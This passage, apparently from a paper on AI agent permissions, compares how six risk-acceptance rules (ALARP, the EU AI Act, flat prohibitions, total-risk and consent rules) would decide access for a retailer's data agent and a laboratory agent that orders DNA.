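The table applies the rules to the retailer's agent and the laboratory agent. For the retailer, one change in 10,000 is harmful and one approver is already in place. For the laboratory, the scientist's approval costs £2 million a year and a pandemic would kill 10 million people. Some of the rules were written for whole systems or companies and have been adapted here.

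| Rule | Address tool that can't merge accounts | Unrestricted write access | DNA orders and laboratory runs without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross disproportion alone, factor 10 | Grant | Grant only the narrower tool | Refuse if approval cuts the yearly chance of a pandemic by more than 1 in 113 million |
| ALARP with a hard limit on access | Grant | Grant only the narrower tool | Refuse |
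| EU AI Act, read literally | Grant after building the £200,000 test copy | Grant only the narrower tool, with the test copy | Reduce the risk by design, then judge whether the rest is acceptable |
| Flat prohibitions alone | Grant | Grant if the agent can't reach its logs, backups or permissions | Refuse |
| Total risk must not exceed benefits (Collman and colleagues) | Grant if the estimate includes unknown risks | Grant if the estimate includes unknown risks | Refuse unless the estimated yearly chance of a pandemic is below about 1 in 11 million |
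| Consent of everyone affected (Ale and colleagues) | Grant for customers who agree | Grant for customers who agree | Refuse |

The rules proposed as stricter than ALARP are not always stricter. For unrestricted write access, flat prohibitions and the total-risk rule both let the retailer skip the narrower tool. ALARP requires that tool because its £30,000 cost is not grossly disproportionate to the £15,000 of harm it prevents. The literal reading of the AI Act is the most demanding about design, but it is unclear what it requires for the laboratory agent, where the stakes are highest.

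Only three of the six rules would block the laboratory agent without an estimate of probability. Of those three, the consent rule would also stop the retailer from using its agent on the records of customers who never replied to the request for consent. The flat prohibitions would let the retailer use the agent on everyone's records without an approver. ALARP with a hard limit avoids both results, but only if the company puts DNA orders on its list of forbidden permissions before an agent requests that permission.
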